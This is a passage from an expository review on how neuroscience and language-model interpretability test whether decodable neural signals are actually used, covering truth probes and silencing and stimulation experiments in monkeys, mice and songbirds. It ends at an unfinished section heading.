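In 2017, Panzeri and colleagues proposed a different behavioural measure, called intersection information. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the amount of information that the stimulus, the neural response and the behaviour all share. Suppose one neuron in an area signals which of two pictures is on the screen, and another signals whether the animal is inclined to press left or right. If the animal ignores the picture and follows its inclination, a researcher could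 decode both the picture and the choice from this area. But no information about the picture reaches the choice, so the intersection information is zero. The measure therefore excludes cases like this one, which separate decoding scores for the picture and the choice would miss. It still can't exclude a copy of a signal that the brain doesn't use, because the copy shares the same information with the stimulus and the choice as the original does.

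### Two lists of criteria

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, set out four criteria for saying that neural activity represents something. One is that the activity corresponds to the thing, which experimenters can establish by recording. Another is that this correspondence helps cause some relevant behaviour. Testing for this causal role requires an intervention, such as a lesion or stimulation, and Baker and colleagues think most experiments in their field don't establish it.

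The third criterion is exclusivity: the behaviour fails without this activity, and nothing else does the same job. If two groups of neurons work in parallel and either can drive the behaviour, neither is *the* representation. To show exclusivity, an experimenter needs a comprehensive view of the nervous system, which is becoming possible in small animals such as zebrafish larvae.

The fourth criterion is teleology, which means the activity must have a purpose that determines when it is wrong. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, if neural activity tracks two things, its purpose must determine which one it is supposed to track. Some philosophers identify this purpose with what evolution or learning selected the activity for, and others with what it contributes to the animal's present goals.

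Pohl and colleagues describe four dimensions instead, and allow that a representation may have each of them to some degree. Three concern information. With *s* for the feature of interest, *r* for the neural response and *n* for some other feature, they are

sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)

invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*)

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and *I* is mutual information, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given". Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, and specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. Invariance is high if the other feature explains little of the remaining variation.

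These definitions also apply to a language model. Suppose a model reads one of 1,024 equally likely statements and has a different activation for each. Half the statements are true, and the true and false ones are each spread evenly over eight topics. The activation then has an entropy of 10 bits, of which truth accounts for 1. Its sensitivity to truth is 1, the maximum, but its specificity is only 0.1. Topic accounts for 3 of the other 9 bits, so the activation's invariance to topic is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67.

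A decoder's performance is an estimate of sensitivity. Sensitivity cannot increase as information passes from one processing stage to the next, so for a visual feature it is greatest in the eye. Specificity and invariance tend to increase at later stages, as the brain separates complex features from simple ones.

The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether later processes use the information. Pohl and colleagues illustrate it with a person deciding whether an apple is ripe enough to eat. Activity that signals ripeness may spill over into a neighbouring area that has no part in the decision. This area is sensitive to ripeness and its activity predicts what the person will do, but it isn't functional. They particularly value evidence from changing the neural response directly while holding the stimulus and task constant, because observation alone can't rule out an unrecorded common cause.

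### Versions for language models

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on this history for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. They distinguish information a model represents from information its computation uses. Unlike Ritchie and colleagues, they use "represented" for all decodable information. To show that a model uses information, they recommend removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected.

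Neuroscientists also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if removing it changes the output, but what it does may remain unclear. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song immediately, yet birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. To identify a role, researchers should state what operation the component performs and predict which later quantities will change and which will not. For example, a model might get true-or-false questions wrong after an ablation because it has lost its information about truth or its ability to follow the instruction to answer "true" or "false". In the first case, it should still give one of those two answers, but less accurately.

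Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar requirements into a procedure. An activation carries information about a property if a probe can predict the property from it. The model uses that information if removing it while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged makes the output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular changes these to 50% each, that is evidence of use. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is not evidence of use, even if it hurts performance, because the model still treats the subject as singular.

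Harding adds that an activation must be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, she would take inputs the model gets wrong and change the activation to indicate the correct label. If the output improves in an expected way, the activation had misrepresented the input. *Representation in large language models* leaves this criterion out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

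Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standards for beliefs put more weight on what the signal tracks. Their accuracy standard applies to settled facts that the model should know, because researchers need to know the answers. On such facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or widely believed in the West. In their earlier work, adding negated sentences to a set of common facts reduced one kind of probe's accuracy from over 80% to 40–60%.

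Coherence helps rule out some of these alternatives. The signal should stay the same when a sentence is rephrased and flip when it is negated, and it should also work for combinations of sentences. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent signal should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work in every domain, so a direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail. A signal for what most Westerners believe could still pass many of these tests, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the network use the signal.

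### What a truth probe's accuracy establishes

The lists agree that a signal must carry information and affect behaviour. They differ mainly in how strictly the signal must track one property, whether it must be the only one doing its job, and whether it needs a standard of correctness. A high accuracy score for a truth probe establishes only the first of these requirements:

| Requirement | Baker and colleagues | Pohl and colleagues | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Established by high accuracy? |
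|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information about truth | Correspondence | Sensitivity | Information | Accuracy | Yes, for statements like those tested |
| Varies with little else | – | Specificity | – | – | No |
| Holds across wordings and topics | – | Invariance | – | Coherence, uniformity | Only if the test varies them |
| Affects behaviour | Causing behaviour | Functionality | Use | Use | No |
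| Is the only signal doing this job | Exclusivity | – | – | – | No |
| Can be wrong by some standard | Teleology | – | Misrepresentation | – | No |

Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on equal numbers of true and false statements and makes both kinds of error equally often. Its outputs then provide about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to know whether a statement is true, so the activation has a sensitivity of at least 0.71. A better probe might recover more. But if some other property matches truth in the test set, the activation may be sensitive to that property instead.

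Further decoding can help test whether a probe has found truth. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on comparisons between numbers and tested it on Spanish translations. Its success provided some evidence of uniformity, because the two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false. Passing more tests of this kind makes it more likely that the probe has found truth, but it does not show that the model uses the signal, because a copy of a truth signal that the model never uses could still be perfectly coherent and uniform.

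Researchers could adapt the reaction-time test by checking whether the model answers more confidently about statements that lie further from the probe's boundary. This would connect the signal to behaviour more closely than accuracy does, but an unused copy of the signal would pass this test too. To meet the criterion of use, researchers have to change the signal. If the model uses it to answer "Is Paris in France?", removing it should bring the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" closer together without otherwise impairing the model's ability to answer.

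Teleology is harder to apply, because developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of. A signal that helps with prediction might have the purpose of tracking what the surrounding text treats as true. If so, marking a popular myth as true would not be a malfunction. A signal might also have no purpose, like the truth signal that appeared as a by-product of memorising facts in one version of Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer. On the backward-looking view, that signal would not represent truth, however accurately a probe could read it. Someone who only wants to know whether a model's answers depend on a signal does not need to settle what the signal's purpose is.

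### Whether the standards are too strict

Exclusivity is a poor fit for systems that spread their work over many parts. Hu and colleagues describe mouse experiments in which either hemisphere of a motor area could maintain the preparation for a movement. They also note that later components of a language model can partly compensate when researchers ablate some of its attention heads, which carry information between tokens. If exclusivity is a condition of use, neither copy of a duplicated signal counts as used, even though the behaviour depends on having at least one.

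Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged also cannot be met exactly, because one activation carries information about many properties. She treats it as an ideal that experiments approximate. Researchers can check how an intervention affects a list of other properties and compare this with the effect of random changes of the same size. If two properties are too closely correlated to separate, she accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activation represents.

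A more suitable standard for distributed systems would be whether a group of signals is necessary together, although this makes it harder to tell which members of the group matter. Suppose a model can no longer answer when signals A and B are both removed. Either signal might be sufficient alone, or the model might use A and not B. Removing each signal separately distinguishes these cases, because without A the model will still answer in the first case but not in the second. Ten candidate signals can be removed in 1,023 different combinations, so researchers need a hypothesis about how the signals work together before they begin.

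## Silencing brain areas whose activity predicts decisions

Many neuroscientists silence a brain area temporarily with muscimol, a drug that stops the neurons around an injection from firing for the rest of the session. Others genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them off, sometimes for only a fraction of a second. In some experiments on monkeys, silencing the areas with the highest choice probabilities impaired decisions the least, which suggests that choice probability doesn't show how much an area contributes to decisions.

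### Motion judgments and areas MT and LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from two brain areas and silenced each of them while monkeys performed the same task. The areas were MT, the motion area, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is active when monkeys plan eye movements. A monkey watched a group of small striped patches, some of which drifted in the same direction, for about a second and reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. During the task, the firing of LIP neurons rose or fell gradually, and faster when the motion was stronger, as if the neurons were adding up evidence for one answer. LIP neurons had a mean choice probability of 0.70, compared with only 0.54 for MT neurons.

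Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol at the sites where they had found the most neurons typical of each area, and used electrodes a millimetre away to check that the neurons had stopped firing. They described each monkey's choices before and after with the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*x* − *α*)))

Here *P* is the probability that the monkey chooses one of the two targets, and *x* is the strength of motion towards that target (negative for motion towards the other). The monkey's bias, *α*, moves the curve left or right, and its sensitivity, *β*, sets how steeply *P* changes with *x*.

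Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by an average of 68.5% over six sessions. For a monkey with no bias and a *β* of 2, this would lower accuracy at a motion strength of 1 from 88% to 65%. Performance recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the drug had not just made the monkeys less alert.

Across 21 sessions, silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and produced no measurable bias. The same hypothetical monkey would still be 87% accurate. These data are consistent with a small contribution from LIP, but not with one close to MT's.

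The drug did affect behaviour in a free-choice task, in which two targets flashed on the screen and the monkey could look at the remembered position of either one. After the injection, monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes a similar pattern in rodents, where silencing the parietal cortex changed free choices but not perceptual judgments. LIP activity can therefore play a causal role in one kind of choice and have no detectable effect on another.

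Katz and colleagues considered whether other parts of the brain had taken over from LIP. The LIP in the other hemisphere was an obvious candidate, so in six more sessions they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves. Performance still did not clearly change. They also found no sign of a deficit that appeared early and then faded, including in 13 sessions where they tracked the monkeys' choices during the drug infusion. They concluded that LIP's decision signals are probably not critical for these judgments and may be feedback from elsewhere or a product of long training. They allowed that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that can do the task without it.

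### Heading judgments and areas MSTd and VIP

A similar mismatch appears when monkeys judge their own direction of movement. The monkey sits on a platform that moves forwards and slightly to the left or right, or watches a pattern on a screen that simulates this movement. It then reports whether it was heading left or right of straight ahead. The dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) both respond to heading. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that individual neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading, but VIP neurons had substantially higher choice correlations. Yet silencing MSTd impaired the monkeys' judgments, while silencing VIP did not.

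The recordings and the VIP injections came from different monkeys, so differences between individual brains might have explained the mismatch. To check this, the researchers found VIP sites in another monkey where neurons had high choice correlations, then injected muscimol at those sites. They got a similar result.

How much each area matters also depends on which sense the monkey is using. The review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion* (Cheng and Gu, 2018) reports that silencing MSTd greatly impaired judgments based on the moving pattern but had much less effect on those based on the platform's movement, which the monkey detects with the balance organs of its inner ear. Silencing a third area, the parieto-insular vestibular cortex, did the reverse. Silencing VIP had no significant effect on either kind of judgment.

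Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues showed that the data are consistent with the brain using VIP for this task, as well as with the brain not using it. In their model, the brain takes a weighted average of two heading estimates, one from each area. When one area is silent, the brain relies entirely on the estimate from the other.

Suppose that the two estimates have independent noise, with a variance of 1 for MSTd and 3 for VIP. If MSTd has weight *a* and VIP has weight 1 − *a*, the variance of the average is

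*a*² × 1 + (1 − *a*)² × 3

With equal weights, the variance is (1 + 3)/4 = 1. Silencing VIP makes *a* equal to 1, and the variance is again 1, so the monkey judges its heading as precisely as before. Losing VIP's information reduces precision, but the brain had been giving this noisy estimate too much weight, and removing that excess weight increases precision by the same amount. Silencing MSTd leaves a variance of 3, which raises the monkey's discrimination threshold by a factor of about 1.7. In this example, the final estimate has a correlation of 0.87 with VIP's estimate and only 0.5 with MSTd's. VIP therefore predicts the choice better, and the brain does use it, but silencing it has no effect on performance.

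The example is close to one of the two solutions that Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found. In that solution, which assumes that noise in the two areas is nearly independent, VIP's noise variance is three times MSTd's, and the brain gives the areas roughly equal weight. The best weighting would give MSTd nearly three times as much weight as VIP.

The other solution assumes that the two areas share noise that averaging within either area can't remove. The brain then gives MSTd about 14 times as much weight as VIP. VIP's high choice correlations come mainly from the noise it shares with MSTd. The choice-correlation formula allows this because a neuron can predict the choice with no weight of its own. Silencing VIP has little effect because the brain already gave it very little weight. That weight is slightly too low, but correcting it would help little because VIP adds so little information.

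Both solutions fit because nobody had measured the noise that the two areas share. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues prefer the one in which VIP has little weight, because the brain would then extract about 80% of the information available from 1,000 neurons, compared with less than 1% in the alternative. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on an expectation about how efficient brains are.

Two experiments could test the solutions more directly. If the brain gives VIP too much weight, partially silencing VIP should improve performance by bringing the weights closer to the best ones. In the example, the variance falls to 0.75 when MSTd's weight reaches 0.75, then rises back to 1 as VIP's influence disappears. Silencing VIP should also roughly double the choice correlations in MSTd, since the monkey's estimate would then come from MSTd alone. If the brain almost ignores VIP, neither change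 should occur.

A simpler possibility is that VIP receives the decision from elsewhere. Such feedback may contribute to VIP's choice signals, but a copy of the decision alone cannot explain their size. The parietal neurons that Zaidel and colleagues found to follow the choice more than the stimulus were in VIP, whereas MSTd neurons mainly followed the heading. Some VIP neurons fired more for leftward headings but also more when the monkey chose right, which would be strange if they were supplying evidence for the choice. If VIP only received a copy of the decision, its choice correlations would equal those expected under optimal reading, but Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found correlations two to three times larger.

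### Compensation

*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) challenged the conclusion that monkeys can make motion judgments just as well without LIP. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too few of the relevant neurons and missed deficits that faded during a session. They mapped LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus made the neurons produce a receptor that let a different drug suppress them.

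Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear bias, monkeys were right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80–100% when the other was. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. In the monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. The neurons remained silent throughout each session, so the drug wearing off does not explain why the bias faded.

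An average over a whole session can hide an effect like this. A bias of 20 percentage points that faded steadily to zero over 300 trials would average 7.5 points over 400 trials, about the length of a typical session in Katz and colleagues' experiment. Averaging over many sessions would reduce the average further if later sessions began with a smaller bias.

The effect of silencing also fades in MT, so a faded deficit is weak evidence that an area is unimportant. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion, on a random half of trials. Over the first 500 trials of longer sessions, monkeys chose that direction less often when the light was on, as if the percentage of dots moving together in that direction had been 3.5 points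 lower. Later in the same sessions, the shift was only 0.7 points and no longer statistically significant, although the light was suppressing the neurons at least as much as before. Most sessions showed no reliable effect when analysed as a whole.

The effect of the light also changed over a much shorter time. Even early in a session, the light affected choices mainly on trials where the stimulus lasted less than about 350 milliseconds. Longer trials showed no systematic bias, even though the suppression was just as strong. The monkeys could not have prepared for the longer trials, because short and long trials came in random order. They also don't seem to have been learning from lost rewards, since they earned about 4% more on trials with the light on. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that the areas that receive signals from MT begin to rely on other neurons when those signals are abnormal,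 but how this might happen is unknown.

Compensation requires another source of the relevant information. Cheng and Gu describe monkeys that had lost the balance organs in both inner ears. The monkeys became much worse at judging their heading on the moving platform, then improved somewhat. They had begun to lean their hands on the cage wall when they moved about, which suggests that they were learning to use touch and body position. But these senses were a poor substitute, and the monkeys' thresholds remained about ten times higher than before the operation. In the motion task used in the LIP experiments, the brain has many more alternatives, including LIP in the other hemisphere and several frontal and midbrain areas with similar decision signals.

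When silencing an area has no effect, the animal can do the task without that area by the time the experimenter measures its performance, but the intact brain may still use the area. Jeurissen and colleagues express this as "causation does not imply necessity".

### Whether the LIP dispute is settled

Jeurissen and colleagues argue that their results explain the earlier null result, because silencing only part of the relevant tissue has a smaller effect and may let nearby neurons compensate faster. They also suggest that the striped patches in the earlier task were so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to accumulate evidence over time. This explanation is plausible, but Katz and colleagues had looked for an effect that faded within or across sessions and found none. They had also used moving dots in a few sessions, where silencing LIP did not disrupt performance either. A direct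 test would vary the silenced volume within the same monkeys and task.

It is also unclear which LIP signal the bias depended on. LIP's gradually rising activity had suggested that it adds up evidence about motion, and losing that evidence might be expected to reduce sensitivity. But silencing LIP had inconsistent effects on sensitivity across the four monkeys. It consistently caused a preference for one side, much like the one Katz and colleagues found in free choices. A signal about which side to favour could produce this preference even if LIP's evidence signal had no effect. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the other hemisphere's LIP also carries evidence for both answers, so silencing LIP in one hemisphere should mainly cause a bias. Their results are consistent with this, but because losing a spatial signal could also cause a bias, they do not show which signal was responsible.

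The result may be different when the stimulus itself appears in the silenced part of the visual field. Katz and colleagues put a choice target there instead, and acknowledged that they had not tested the other arrangement. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* describes separate silencing experiments by Freedman and colleagues, which indicate that LIP has a causal role in evaluating task-relevant stimuli. LIP may therefore contribute to some judgments about stimuli even if it contributes little to the standard motion task.

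### Damage beyond the silenced area

Silencing can also make an area look more important than it is. Otchy and colleagues showed this in 2015, partly with zebra finches, which lose their song when an experimenter silences a region called NIf but recover it after permanent damage to that region. NIf sends signals to HVC, one of the main areas that control song. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird*, which summarises these experiments and others, reports that lesions of NIf in adults disrupt the order of the song for only hours to days. Whatever the bird needs to produce its learned song must therefore be present outside NIf or be quickly replaceable.

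One explanation is diaschisis, in which damage to one area disrupts others connected to it. HVC normally receives input from NIf, and suddenly losing that input could disrupt HVC's activity even if the input carries no instructions for the song. The song would recover once HVC had adjusted. An experimenter who silenced NIf for only an afternoon would see the disruption and might wrongly conclude that NIf stores part of the song.

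A bird might also recover if NIf had contributed to the song and other areas had learned to replace it, so recovery alone does not show that this explanation is right. The bias after LIP silencing may likewise have faded because other areas took over LIP's contribution to the decision, or because LIP's sudden silence disturbed the areas that make the decision and they then adjusted. One observation favours the first possibility. At the end of sessions, Jeurissen and colleagues offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides, and the monkeys still strongly preferred the treat on the side that the silenced LIP did not serve. This preference should have faded too if their brains had simply returned to balance. It seems more likely that they had learned to compensate in the particular task they were practising.

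The time a behaviour takes to recover is not a reliable guide to the cause either. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a song area, in adult birds, which probably upset the balance of activity there. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very close to the originals, although some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal.

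*Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus* (Nam, Shin and colleagues, 2026) traced one such indirect effect to a particular structure. The researchers trained mice to lick a spout on the right if a device had moved one of their right whiskers, and a spout on the left if it had not. Signals from the right whiskers reach the left somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and the left superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals respond quickly to events around them. Within 100 milliseconds of a faint stimulus, a linear decoder could predict the mouse's choice with 77.5% accuracy from the cortex and 79.5% from the colliculus. The difference was not statistically significant, so decoding gave no reason to think one area mattered more than the other.

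Silencing the left cortex made the mice report fewer stimuli. Most of the effect of silencing one side came from an imbalance between the two hemispheres rather than from lost information about touch. With the left cortex silenced, the mice also said "yes" less often when nothing had touched the whisker, and their sensitivity did not reliably change. Silencing the right cortex, which receives little direct input from the right whiskers, made them say "yes" more often. Silencing both sides together barely changed their bias and reduced their sensitivity only slightly.

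Nam and colleagues then applied decoders trained on normal trials to trials with the left cortex silenced. Decoding accuracy from the cortex fell to 50.8%, about chance, as expected given that the light had removed over 90% of its baseline firing. But activity in the colliculus still predicted the mice's altered choices with 79.1% accuracy, and its responses to faint stimuli had weakened in a way that resembled the change in behaviour.

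This is still a correlation, so they also destroyed part of the left colliculus. The mice became much worse at detecting touch but could still detect some strong stimuli. Silencing the cortex then made no further difference, so the cortex had been affecting the mice's decisions largely through the colliculus. An experimenter who had only silenced the cortex would have found a causal effect but misunderstood how it worked.

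### Widespread signals and a few areas that matter

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, compared decoding and silencing across most of the upper surface of the mouse cortex. Mice saw striped patterns on screens to their left and right and turned a wheel to bring the one with higher contrast to the centre. If there was no pattern, they had to keep the wheel still. The researchers measured activity across this area, then used light to silence 52 sites, one at a time, on randomly chosen trials.

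Activity in most of the imaged areas predicted whether a mouse was about to move, and the signal was strongest in the primary motor cortex and the area for touch. Yet silencing these two areas did not change how often the mice moved. Silencing the motor cortex only reduced the peak speed of the wheel by about a fifth.

Only the visual cortex and a frontal area called MOs carried information about the pattern on the opposite side. Silencing the visual cortex biased the mice against that pattern by 35%, and silencing MOs did so by 22%. Silencing biased choices more at sites whose activity better predicted whether there was a pattern on the opposite side. Decoding accuracy was therefore a good guide to the effect of silencing when the decoder predicted the stimulus, but a poor one when it predicted the movement.

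A brief pulse of light in the visual cortex impaired performance only if it came no later than about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. In MOs, the pulse had to come between about 50 and 170 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. In both areas, this period ended around when the area carried the most information about the pattern.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues then built a model that predicts choices from a weighted sum of activity in the visual cortex and MOs on both sides. They fitted the weights using only trials without silencing, then set one area's activity to zero and calculated how choices should change. The model predicted that silencing either area would make mice miss more patterns, but only silencing the visual cortex would make them turn the wheel the wrong way more often. New silencing experiments gave results close to these predictions. General disruption would be unlikely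 to produce the kinds of error predicted for each area.

The negative results are less conclusive. The researchers silenced one place at a time and acknowledge that other areas might have compensated, or that the signal to move might be spread so widely that removing a small part makes no difference. Random, brief silencing gives the brain less opportunity to learn a new strategy than hours of silencing with muscimol, but the experiment on MT found compensation within a fraction of a second.

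### From a silenced area to a used signal

Silencing several areas together can reveal that one area can take over for another. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Monkeys that lose either area have trouble making rapid eye movements for a while and then recover, but if they lose both, the problem persists.

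However, silencing more of the brain can have less effect on decisions. In the whisker task, silencing the cortex on both sides had less effect than silencing it on one side. An experimenter who only silenced both sides at once might have concluded that the cortex hardly affects the decision.

Experimenters can also record from an area while silencing it to see what happens to its decision signals. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* does this with local field potentials, which are voltage fluctuations produced by many cells around an electrode. The researchers calculated choice probability from these fluctuations in MT and another visual area, V4, before and after stopping the neurons there from firing. If a decision signal remains when the local neurons are silent, it must come from elsewhere, so it isn't evidence that those neurons contribute to the decision.

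Even a clear deficit with good controls shows only that a behaviour depends on an area, not which of the area's many signals it uses. The impairment after silencing MT was specific to motion in one part of the visual field, so the monkeys had very likely been using MT's information about motion. Silencing LIP is harder to interpret because LIP carries signals about both the evidence and which way the monkey might look. Muscimol removes both, so it cannot show which one the decision depends on.

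## Stimulating neurons and the limits of what it shows

Electrical stimulation can be more selective than silencing a brain area, which removes every signal the area carries. Neurons with similar preferences often lie close together, and a weak current from a fine electrode makes mainly the nearest ones fire. If the rest of the brain uses their firing as evidence for one answer, the extra firing should make the animal give that answer more often.

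### Adding motion to MT

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the classic experiment in MT, which Salzman, Britten and Newsome carried out. Neurons in MT form columns, and those in the same column prefer the same direction of motion. Monkeys watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random. The shared motion was either in the preferred direction of the neurons at the electrode tip or in the opposite direction. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters passed a 10-microamp current through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible. The monkeys were rewarded for correctly reporting the direction of the shared motion, so they gained nothing by letting the current influence their reports.

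The size of the effect comes from the same kind of curve that Katz and colleagues used in their silencing experiments, with an extra term for the current:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*x* + *sI*)))

*P* is now the probability that the monkey chooses the neurons' preferred direction, and *x* is the percentage of dots moving that way. *β* is again the monkey's sensitivity, and *I* is 1 on trials with current and 0 on the others. The current moves the curve sideways by *s*, so it has the same effect on choices as making *s*% more of the dots move in the preferred direction.

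In two of the experiments, *s* was 7.7 and 20.1. If a monkey's *β* were 0.1, these shifts would raise its share of preferred choices from 50% to 68% and 88%, respectively, when the dots had no overall direction. The researchers stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant shift at 30 of them. At 29 of the 30, the shift was towards the neurons' preferred direction.

Stimulation also changes judgments of the ambiguous rotating cylinder that researchers have used to measure choice probability in MT. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, stimulating MT in one monkey shifted these judgments by about two-thirds of the monkey's threshold, although stimulation at two sites caused significant shifts in the wrong direction.

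### Decodable signals that fail the test

In the classic experiment, the current had no significant effect at about half of the sites, although the neurons there signalled direction clearly. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) offers a possible reason. Most MT neurons also respond to depth, which they detect from small differences between the images in the two eyes. DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging the direction of moving dots. Neurons at every site were strongly tuned to direction, and at some sites they were also strongly tuned to depth.

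In two of the monkeys, stimulation had less effect at sites with stronger depth tuning (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). At one site with weak depth tuning, the current had as much effect as the motion of 38.7% of the dots, while at a site with strong depth tuning it had no measurable effect. Separate recordings from 571 sites showed no correlation between the strength of depth tuning and the strength of direction tuning. An observer could therefore expect to decode direction about equally well from either kind of site, but these two monkeys relied mainly on sites with weak depth tuning.

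The sites with strong depth tuning could still affect behaviour. When one of the two monkeys judged depth instead of direction, stimulation had more effect at these sites and little or none at the others. Their direction signal therefore appears to have had little or no causal role in judging direction, even though the same neurons contributed to judgments of depth.

In the third monkey, stimulation often worked regardless of a site's depth tuning. This monkey could also judge direction from weaker motion than the other two could, as we would expect if it used more of MT's neurons. Whether the brain uses a decodable signal may therefore vary between individuals that have learned the same task.

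Stimulating the heading areas MSTd and VIP also has different effects, as silencing them did. Cheng and Gu report that stimulating MSTd biases judgments of heading based on a moving pattern, while stimulating VIP does not, even though VIP activity predicts the monkey's choice better. In an experiment summarised in the Institute of Neuroscience's *New Insights into Decoding Mechanisms of Sensory Signals* (2018), Xuefei Yu and Yong Gu compared VIP with MT and MST, the larger area that contains MSTd. Some neurons again preferred one direction of motion but the opposite choice. Stimulation in MT and MST biased choices towards the motion the neurons preferred, rather than the choice associated with their activity. At sites where the two conflicted, predicting the effect of stimulation from choice signals would have given the wrong direction.

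However, a failure to change behaviour is hard to interpret. Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, distinguish the selectivity of a site from its efficacy. Neurons may carry the right signal, but stimulating them may have too little effect on the rest of the brain to change behaviour. Stimulating VIP can affect behaviour, since Cheng and Gu describe experiments in which it evoked complex facial movements. It also biased heading judgments when the monkeys were making smooth eye movements. VIP's heading signal may therefore matter only when the eyes are moving, or the stimulation may affect the judgments through signals about eye movements.

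The brain can use a signal carried by neurons that also carry other signals. Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex*, trained monkeys to report either the direction of sideways movement or the direction of rotation from a moving pattern. Many sites in the visual area MSTd responded to both. At one site that preferred clockwise rotation and rightward motion, the same current led to more "clockwise" answers about rotation and more "right" answers about sideways movement. Stimulation had the expected effect on both judgments on average, though not at every site.

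### Effects through other areas

In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys. The monkeys could report the direction of moving dots at any time by looking at one of two targets, one of which was always in the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons served. Stimulation made the monkeys choose that target more often, as if an extra 2.1% of the dots had moved toward it for one monkey and 1.0% for the other. They also chose it faster, and took longer to choose the other target.

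Hanks and colleagues concluded that these LIP neurons have a causal role in the decision, but acknowledged that some of the effect might have come from other areas. A nerve impulse normally starts near a neuron's cell body and travels out along its axon, the fibre that connects it to other neurons. An electric current can start an impulse partway along an axon, which then also travels backwards to the cell body. Some axons in LIP may belong to neurons in other areas with decision signals, such as the frontal eye fields. If the current sends impulses back to those neurons and out along their other branches, it could change the decision without acting through LIP's own neurons.

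Effects that travel forwards from LIP do not raise the same problem. If LIP neurons normally influence decisions, they must do so through other areas, so stimulating them should change activity there too. In practice, the two kinds of effect are hard to separate. *Effective Connectivity of Depth-Structure–Selective Patches in the Lateral Bank* combined stimulation of LIP with brain scans and found more activity in several other parietal and visual areas, and in the frontal eye fields in three of six sessions. The scans could not show how the current's effects reached these areas.

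Even a weak, brief current can affect distant neurons. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues applied 15 microamps for 120 milliseconds to single electrodes in a 4-by-4-millimetre grid in monkey prefrontal cortex. The effect generally decreased with distance, but some distant groups of neurons responded strongly, and which groups did depended on the electrode.

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, explain why random assignment does not solve this problem. If the experimenter decides at random which trials include stimulation, a difference in behaviour between trials with and without it must be due to the stimulation. But the experimenter has not randomised activity in the areas that respond to the stimulation. That activity is still only correlated with the behaviour, so the experiment cannot show which of those areas produced the effect.

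### Strong currents and stray light

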